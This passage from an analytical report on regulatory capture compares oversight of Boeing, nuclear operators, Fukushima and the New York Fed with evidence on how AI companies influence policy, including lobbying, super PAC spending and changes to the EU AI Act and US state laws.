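The FAA had powers that could have made Boeing more careful, but it used them gently. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, which it settled for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was almost $20 billion. According to a 2019 *Washington Post* article that the House committee cites, Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations and the FAA had not imposed the extra penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite's case for starting with persuasion depends on a company expecting harsher treatment if persuasion fails, and Boeing had little reason to expect that.

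Some FAA technical experts did object to Boeing's designs, but the committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled them and sided with the company, including one about the cables that control the MAX's rudder and one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49% of those who answered believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason employees stay silent. In Boeing's own 2016 survey of its representatives, 39% of those who answered said they had felt "undue pressure". Unhappy employees may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the percentages are a rough guide, but it is still a bad sign that staff on both sides report the same problem.

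The House committee calls this regulatory capture. The term fits the FAA managers who overruled their experts in Boeing's favour, although Carpenter and Moss would also want proof that the company's influence caused those decisions. It fits the simulator test much less well, because there the FAA trusted a company that was not being open with it. Even an independent FAA would not have known about that result unless it had demanded the records or run the test itself.

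AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) reports that Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a Justice Department charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, the unit that advises on pilot training. The sum included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* notes that Boeing admitted the conspiracy in the agreement. The group learned how the 737 Max's MCAS software had changed only during the investigation of the first crash, according to Fox Business's *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge at the department's request, after a further agreement with Boeing.

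The FAA's successes differ from its failure on the MAX mostly in what the agency trusted people to do. ASRS relies on pilots to describe their mistakes, but the FAA still decides which rules to change. On the MAX, the agency relied on Boeing employees to judge Boeing's own product, when an unfavorable finding could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. A government would take a much smaller risk by asking AI labs to report incidents than by letting a lab certify its own model as safe.

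### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

US nuclear operators went further than the airlines and began to inspect each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that competing companies accepted these inspections because a serious accident at any plant might turn the public and the government against all of them.

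The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to examine each plant, including people who run similar plants elsewhere. These visitors know which shortcuts are tempting and what a badly run control room looks like. They give their findings to the company's managers in confidence, which should encourage candour. INPO can also embarrass a chief executive in front of his peers, but unlike the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it can't shut down a plant.

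The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the NRC's power mattered. INPO's peer inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but its owner didn't fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

This helps explain why INPO looks more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. Chemical companies also suffer when one of them has a disaster, but their code carried no penalties. The evidence for INPO is weaker in one respect, because King and Lenox had a comparison group when they studied the chemical code. Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement in plant performance is due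 to INPO. INPO's reports are also confidential, so the public has to take much of its work on trust.

### Fukushima and a regulator that knew

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the reactor cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. In 2012 an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

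The commission found that TEPCO and the regulator had both known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator did not make TEPCO act on the warning. On the related danger of a long power failure, a government safety body even asked the operators to write the explanation of why they did not need to prepare for one. Policy failed even though disclosure had succeeded, at least on the central risk, whereas the main problem with MCAS had been ignorance.

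This was more likely because the regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A strict order to TEPCO would have undermined the ministry's own policy. US state bank supervisors had a milder form of the same conflict because of their concern for the local economy. TEPCO feared that new safety requirements would interrupt its operations and strengthen lawsuits to close its plants.

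Japanese nuclear operators depended on each other's safety as much as American ones did. By May 2012, after the Fukushima accident, every reactor in Japan was out of service, including those of companies that had nothing to do with Fukushima. Yet before the accident, this shared risk had not led to strict peer inspection backed by a regulator willing to close a plant. A common interest in avoiding disaster seems to help only if companies recognise it in advance and somebody can force the weakest of them to improve. Japan and the United States also differ in earthquake risk, law and politics, so two cases can't show how much of the contrast comes from the regulators.

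### Deference at the New York Fed

Bank supervisors have better access to the companies they oversee than the FAA had to Boeing's test results. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest US banks, and it can demand their internal records and place its staff in their offices. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what went wrong. In his 2009 report, *Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, he concluded from interviews with New York Fed staff that supervisors had been too deferential to banks. As a result, they were slower to look for problems and less forceful when they found them.

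Beim also described an organisation in which people were afraid to disagree with their superiors, which probably made the deference worse. An examiner who suspects that a bank is hiding losses has to challenge the bank and then persuade her own managers. If both conversations are unpleasant, she may settle for a mild comment in a long report. Something similar seems to have happened to the FAA engineers whose managers sided with Boeing.

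Even a bank supervisor with a legal right to every document depends on the bank's staff to explain which ones matter. She gets quicker and fuller answers if she stays on good terms with them. Over time, she may start to avoid questions that would spoil the relationship, even though she needs the information in order to ask them. This is close to the cultural capture that Kwak describes, which can happen without bribes, job offers or lies.

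Beim's evidence is limited because he interviewed people after a crisis, when past mistakes look clearer than they did at the time, and because interviews can't show how much smaller the losses would have been with tougher supervision. But the New York Fed commissioned the report itself, and its employees had little to gain by inventing faults in their own work. *Inconsistent Regulators* found that federal examiners were stricter than state ones, but this doesn't contradict Beim's finding because the study left out the largest banks.

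### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who held the information | Who could check it | Penalty behind cooperation | Did firms share the cost of one firm's failure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting (ASRS) | Pilots and other aviation workers | The FAA, if it had another source | Fines and suspensions, with a waiver for honest mistakes | Partly | Over 1.5 million reports; effect on safety unknown |
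| CAST | Airlines, manufacturers and agencies | Members, by comparing data | None for declining a voluntary measure, but FAA rules still applied | Largely | Fatality risk fell 83% in ten years; CAST's share unknown |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and FAA staff who saw fragments | Strong powers, but small fines in practice | Little, since Airbus could gain | Two crashes and 346 deaths |
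| INPO | Plant operators | Peers from other plants, and the NRC | The NRC could close a plant, and did | Yes | Plant performance improved; INPO's share unknown |
| Fukushima | TEPCO and, on the main risk, the regulator | The regulator, which relied heavily on operators | Legal powers that the regulator did not use | Yes, as became clear afterwards | Three meltdowns |
| New York Fed | Large banks | Supervisors with wide access | Strong powers that supervisors hesitated to use | Partly, through a general crisis | Weak response to problems before 2008 |

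The regulators in the three failures all had serious legal powers, so those powers alone were not enough. The NRC had closed Peach Bottom, whereas the FAA had settled 13 investigations with Boeing for a trivial sum. In the successful cases, someone independent of the company also received or checked information: NASA staff, rival airlines or engineers from another plant. AI labs might cooperate, as airlines do, on a danger that threatens them all, such as the theft of their models. But a lab that delays a release helps its rivals, which puts it in much the same position as Boeing was in with Airbus.

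Six cases can't show how often close relationships work, because investigators don't choose cases at random. Suppose 90 of 100 close relationships prevent accidents and 10 end in disaster. If investigators study every disaster but only two of the successes, 10 of the 12 cases on record will be failures. The failures are also better documented, because inquiries can compel testimony, while accounts of success often come from people who want credit for it. But some relationships that look successful have already failed and, by luck, not yet caused an accident. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash, and during that time the FAA's relationship with Boeing would have looked like a success.

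## Interviews, lobbying records and public comments on AI policy

Researchers who study AI companies' influence on policy rarely get internal records like the Boeing meeting minutes that the House committee investigating the 737 MAX could read. They have instead interviewed experts, coded news stories, counted the sources cited in public comments and added up the lobbying spending that US law requires companies to disclose. These methods mostly capture attempts at influence, which are easier to observe than their effects.

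### What experts reported in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favor some goals too heavily over others. They mentioned six channels of influence most often.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
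|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems officials work on | 15 |
| Advocacy | Arguing for or against a policy | 13 |
| Academic capture | Steering research, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what outsiders learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to people they look up to | 7 |
| Media capture | Steering press coverage | 7 |

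The counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The sample of 17 is also small. Even if it were a random draw from all experts on US AI policy, 10 mentions would be compatible with between about 36% and 78% of those experts holding the same view.

Information management and cultural capture matter most for Hatfield-Dodds's claim. About half the experts raised information management by labs, which is the opposite of what a trusting relationship is supposed to encourage. Fewer than half raised cultural capture through status. Such capture may be uncommon or just hard to see, since an official who defers to someone she admires will probably think she has been persuaded.

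The interviews describe 2024, when AI labs were new to Washington. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). The six channels do not include political donations, which experts would probably mention more if asked the same questions after the 2026 elections.

### Counting tactics in news stories

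In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 press articles for signs of regulatory capture. They listed 27 "mechanisms", from lobbying and private meetings to hype and conference sponsorship, and found 249 instances.

The team drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that its members had collected because they dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Searches for these periods returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters stories, then only those with words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "summit" in the headline, and then chose the relevant ones by hand before sampling.

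These choices greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the team's own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is. Reuters reports on events, so it seldom covers lobbyists' routine meetings.

Two team members read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Discussion can correct simple oversights, but with so little initial agreement, another team might well have reached a total far from 249.

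The list also includes conduct that Carpenter and Moss would not count as capture. One mechanism, disregarding existing laws, covers reported breaches of copyright and privacy law, but a company can break copyright law without influencing any regulator. Other mechanisms, such as complaining publicly about unfair rules, are attempts at influence that may fail.

Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they state that they do not seek to measure its extent, and a count of labels in selected articles can't support that urgency on its own. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics. Among the articles that portrayed regulation as red tape, six also reported lobbying and six reported private meetings with officials. These counts suggest a link between close contact and opposition to regulation, but they are too small to establish a pattern, and officials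 who already disliked regulation may have been more willing to meet the companies.

### Information capture and public comments

When a US agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in 2010 that this duty can lead to what she called information capture, in which well-resourced companies gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

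Suppose an agency proposes a rule on testing AI models, and one company replies with 900 pages of technical analysis. Officials have to work through it, but a charity with two employees can't check or answer it. The officials therefore hear few objections and gradually adopt the company's framing of the problem. Every page might be accurate, unlike the slanted advice in the formal models, because the company gains its advantage by submitting more than others can handle.

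Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected comments on 40 federal dockets about AI (a docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information). After they discarded mass mailings and attachments shorter than two pages, 2,664 comments remained. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. In a hand-labeled set, the model found about 90% of the sentences containing citations, and about 18% of the sentences it picked out were wrong.

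A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, universities cited 2.40 times as many, civil society groups 2.32 times as many and trade associations 1.67 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Companies' comments contain less technical evidence than other commenters' comments of equal length. This counts against the version of information capture in which industry wins by supplying most of the research that officials see. Wagner was worried about the total volume of information, which an equal-length comparison could miss, but the totals show the same pattern. Businesses filed more comments than any other group, yet in one of the study's tabulations they cited 748 research works, compared with 1,302 for civil society groups and 1,146 for universities.

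The study does not rule out other versions of the idea. A lab's most valuable information is what it has learned from its own unreleased models, which it can describe without citing anything. The study also left out supplementary reports attached to comments and grouped AI labs with all other businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that this reflects a division of labour, in which companies write informal comments and their associations make the legal arguments.

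Commenters in every group commonly cite their own work, but a few organizations do it far more than the rest. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. They included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The comparison includes only 117 business citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as something to investigate in later research.

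Tran and colleagues go beyond their data when they describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options before officials. They did not examine how commenters used their sources, and a campaigner can cite 20 studies that all support one conclusion. They themselves cite research which found that US congressional committees and think tanks aligned with opposing parties shared only 5% of their cited papers.

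It is unclear whether the public comments on AI affected policy, since many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may acknowledge a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

The data don't include private communication between labs and officials. Critics can read a lab's public comments and answer its arguments, which is what makes opposed advisers valuable in Krishna and Morgan's model, but they can't respond to what a lab says in a phone call they don't know about. A lab with good access might put little effort into its public comments because it has already explained its position in person.

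### What the labs spend on lobbying

US companies that lobby the federal government report their spending every quarter. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly twice as much, according to *Financial Times* figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to the filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Together, the two labs spent about $9.4 million over the nine months.

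POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The amounts in the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in accounting methods, and the lower figure is safer for comparisons.

The labs' spending on lobbying has grown fast from a low base. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives the labs' figures for the first quarter of 2026, and Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry, lists those of the larger technology companies. Bloomberg Government's *PhRMA Lobbying Remains Near Record High, PBMs Drop* (2026) covers the drug companies' main trade group, and OpenSecrets' *Drug Companies Boosted Lobbying by 23 Percent Ahead of TrumpRX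 Launch* (2026) covers the whole drug industry.

| Who paid | Federal lobbying, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.0 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million |
| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | $4.1 million |
| Meta | $7.1 million |
| PhRMA, the drug companies' trade group | $12.2 million |
| Pharmaceutical and health products industry | $131 million |

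OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about a fiftieth as much on lobbying as the pharmaceutical industry. This comparison slightly understates the AI industry's lobbying because it compares two companies with hundreds and leaves out Google DeepMind, whose lobbying is included in Alphabet's total along with advertising and antitrust. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* uses a broader measure and reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Bloomberg Government puts all federal lobbying that year at about $5.3 billion.

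According to Fortune (2026), six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta together employed 174 of them.

Lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised but not what it asked for. An OpenSecrets article republished by the radio station KNSI notes that they don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, or how much it spent on each issue. In the third quarter, for example, OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. Hatfield-Dodds had named antitrust law as an obstacle to labs agreeing to stop dangerous work, so this protection could serve the public. It could also help rivals coordinate in ways that harm their customers, and the filing doesn't distinguish between the two.

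Figures for Brussels are harder to compare because the EU's lobbying register asks companies for a yearly estimate within a band, not an exact quarterly sum. Birhane and colleagues cite reporting that the EU's technology bills, including those on AI, attract more corporate lobbying than any others. They also cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group says technology companies weakened safety obligations and won exemptions for key AI products. It is probably right that the companies pressed hard, but that doesn't show that their pressure changed the law.

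### Super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they do not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) report in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the group generally opposes AI regulation and that an affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for federal rules that would preempt state laws. Public First supports stricter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit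 linked to Public First, on condition that the money not go towards elections.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races undecided when the article was published. For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, gave $486 million to help Republicans in general, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026).

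A win rate is weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If it had picked 48 candidates who each had an 85% chance of winning without its help, it could have expected about 41 to win if its advertisements had no effect.

Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. It spent $8 million against him, less than the $15 million Public First spent supporting him. The attacks may have worked better than the support, or voters may have preferred his opponent for reasons unrelated to AI, and one race isn't enough evidence to tell which.

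The victory also hurt the winners. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and observers he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. However, most of the $74.7 million spent on losing campaigns was cryptocurrency money from a single Senate race in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence about AI spending. The AI groups also disagreed with each other. One of the wins was Manny Rutinel's in Colorado, where Public First's network had spent $600,000 against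 his opponent because it wanted more regulation.

The national swing toward Democrats also makes the losses hard to interpret. Democrats gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate, and much of the money spent on losing candidates had gone to Republicans. The advertisements may have won votes, but too few to overcome the swing.

Results from California suggest that money can matter more in less prominent races. Two groups, one funded mostly by Meta and Google and the other mainly by two investors, spent $41 million on state legislative campaigns, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *More moderate Democrats are heading to California's legislature* (2026). They backed moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones, and almost all their favoured candidates won. Ada Briceño, a labour leader and losing candidate, said that outside spending had kept her out of the general election.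 Her own polling had put her well ahead before the advertisements started. She is not a neutral source, but voters usually know less about candidates for a state assembly than about senators, so advertising plausibly sways more of them.

### From spending to influence

A candidate who wins with an industry's help may still vote against that industry. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he endorsed state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in Congress, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

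High lobbying spending can also be a sign of weakness. POGO notes that federal lawmakers had introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. A company facing hostile bills has a reason to hire more lobbyists, so its spending may rise while it is losing the policy debate.

Money from opposing sides also partly cancels out, so adding the two networks' spending together would not measure "AI influence". Public First's spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action and told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

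But a company that spends little may still have influence. A super PAC with a large reserve may not need to spend it to deter legislators who remember what happened to Bores. The only sign of this influence would be that some bills are never introduced. Preventing a law is also easier than passing one, as NDTV Profit notes, since a federal bill has to get through both chambers and avoid a presidential veto. A group could lose most of its competitive races and still have enough allies in the Senate to block the bills it most opposes.

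A lab researcher whom a minister trusts can change the minister's mind in a ten-minute conversation, at an expense too small to notice in a quarterly lobbying total. Lobbying records therefore cover influence that companies have to pay for, which is probably not the kind Hatfield-Dodds had in mind.

### Job moves between governments and AI companies

People who change jobs take relationships with them. In the 100 articles they examined, Birhane and colleagues found ten high-profile cases of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials held a stake in a company while in office. The example they name is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI lab.

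These ten cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because six came from the 25 articles in the team's own collection and all ten were prominent enough to make the news. Reporters would seldom cover an engineer who leaves a government testing body for a lab, although her earlier judgements about that lab's models could matter more than a former minister's advice.

The cases also don't show whether anyone behaved differently because of the move. A government body that tests a few dozen models a year will never produce as much data as Tabakovic and Wollmann used to detect favouritism among patent examiners. But governments could publish which officials tested or negotiated over each lab's models, and where those officials worked before and afterwards, so that outsiders could at least examine individual cases.

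## What AI companies asked for and what the laws say

Comparing a company's written request with successive drafts of a law gives some evidence of what the company got for its efforts, which spending totals and job moves can't show. But a match alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, which also requires evidence that the company caused the change and that the change harmed the public interest.

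### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. It put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and wrote little about general-purpose models. During 2022, EU lawmakers considered treating general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI objected in a paper it sent to EU officials that September, which TIME published in 2023. The company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system, although customers might put it to high-risk uses.

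The European Parliament's 2023 text left general-purpose systems off the high-risk list, as OpenAI had asked. But it also created separate duties for companies like OpenAI that make foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's request caused the exemption. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and lawmakers could have agreed with OpenAI on the merits, because the same model is much more dangerous when it ranks job applicants than when it suggests recipes.

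Companies did worse in late 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had pressed for lighter rules, and Mistral had the help of Cédric O, the former minister whom Birhane and colleagues give as an example of the revolving door. In December the negotiators kept binding duties anyway and added stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Open-source developers, including Mistral, got relief from some of the paperwork. It is hard to credit even that concession to lobbying alone, because the French government already wanted a French AI champion.

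The Act left many details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters. Between the first draft and the final code of July 2025, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks that companies must always assess to a list of risks to consider. Meta had attacked the drafts for going beyond the Act, but the drafters may have had their own reasons to concentrate on catastrophic risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about such risks, was one of the people who led the drafting. Meta refused to sign the final code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

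The closest match in Europe is the delay of the high-risk duties. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, then proposed a delay that November in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which became law in 2026. Duties for uses such as hiring, which were due to start in August 2026, will now start in December 2027. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and several governments also wanted more time. The delay also left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so it helped companies that use AI in hiring or medical devices more than it helped the labs.

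### California and New York

The clearest evidence that a lab changed a bill comes from SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and answer to the state's attorney general. In July, Anthropic wrote to legislators asking them to drop a proposed state agency for such models and to limit penalties for companies whose models had not yet caused harm. In August, the legislature dropped the agency and allowed civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, acknowledged that he had accepted changes that Anthropic and others proposed.

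Wiener's acknowledgement provides evidence of causation that most such cases lack. It doesn't prove capture, though, because the loss to the public depends on whether earlier penalties would have prevented a disaster or mostly punished companies for paperwork mistakes. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should regulate these risks, but when Newsom vetoed the bill, his stated objection was that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill.

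In 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to count a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government, and got only a much narrower provision on incident reporting. Legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits, which suited every company the bill covered. But Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing SB 1047, and their report's emphasis on transparency helps explain why SB 53 requires less.

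New York's RAISE Act moved further towards the industry's position. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%, to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the result. Companies do have a legitimate interest in similar rules across two large states, and New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

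In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills on outside checks of AI, with the backing of OpenAI and Anthropic. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence in some injury and property lawsuits if a licensed private body had certified their models. A lab might support such a scheme for the check, the legal protection or both, so its support alone is weak evidence of its motive.

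### Preemption

AI companies have tried harder to stop state laws altogether than to shape individual ones. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in exchange for companies' voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That summer Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the moratorium, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt to pass one through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

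In December 2025, President Trump then issued an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". Republicans were divided. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objecting that an executive order cannot block states. In January, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House panel that he wanted to spare startups from complying with many different sets of state rules, but Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that he gave few details of what would replace them.

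The order may have had its largest effect in Colorado. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and legislators rewrote it before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices in May 2026, and that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thinks the new law lacks many important safety and testing requirements. xAI set out to defeat the original law and largely succeeded, with the federal government as its ally. But Polis had expressed doubts about the Act when he signed it, so he might have wanted a rewrite even without the lawsuits. This kind of influence also doesn't require trust between a company and the state it is suing.

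In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the group's economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depended on the group's own assumptions. An official who wanted to use the estimate would have to trust the group or redo the analysis.

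In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a 269-page draft bill that would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In return, labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have needed outside audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Tech Times reports that labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. They had reason to worry, because Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) would be "federalized", according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

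The sponsors split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a piece in the opinion newsletter amuseonx, cites Washington Examiner reports that OpenAI's lobbyists backed some of the act's provisions. On 19 November Trahan published a plan to change the act's preemption clause so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

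Companies that wanted preemption had a sympathetic White House throughout this period but still got no statute. Governors and legislators of both parties wanted to keep their own powers, and a good relationship with the president did little to change their minds.

### Requests and outcomes compared

| Case | What companies asked for | What happened | Who or what else favoured that outcome | Capture shown by Carpenter and Moss's standard? |
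|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose systems | OpenAI: don't treat them as high-risk | Separate binding duties instead | Similar views at Microsoft and Google; a reasonable case on the merits | No |
| EU, foundation models | Mistral and Aleph Alpha: lighter rules | Binding duties, with some open-source relief | For the relief: France's wish for a national AI company | No |
| EU code of practice | Meta: no duties beyond the Act | Discrimination became a risk to consider; Meta did not sign | Possibly the drafters' own priorities | No |
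| EU Digital Omnibus | More than 40 companies: a two-year pause | High-risk duties delayed; model duties unchanged | Late standards; several governments | Partly |
| California SB 1047 | Anthropic: amendments. OpenAI, Google and Meta: no bill | Many amendments adopted, then a veto | Democrats in Congress; Newsom's doubts about the bill's scope | Influence shown, public loss not |
| California SB 53 | OpenAI: accept compliance with EU or federal schemes | Mostly refused | Expert advice in favour of transparency | No |
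| New York RAISE Act | Industry: veto or weaken it | Lower fines and no ban on risky releases | A wish to match California | Partly |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | OpenAI and Anthropic: pass them | Newsom signed both | Legislators who wanted outside checks | No |
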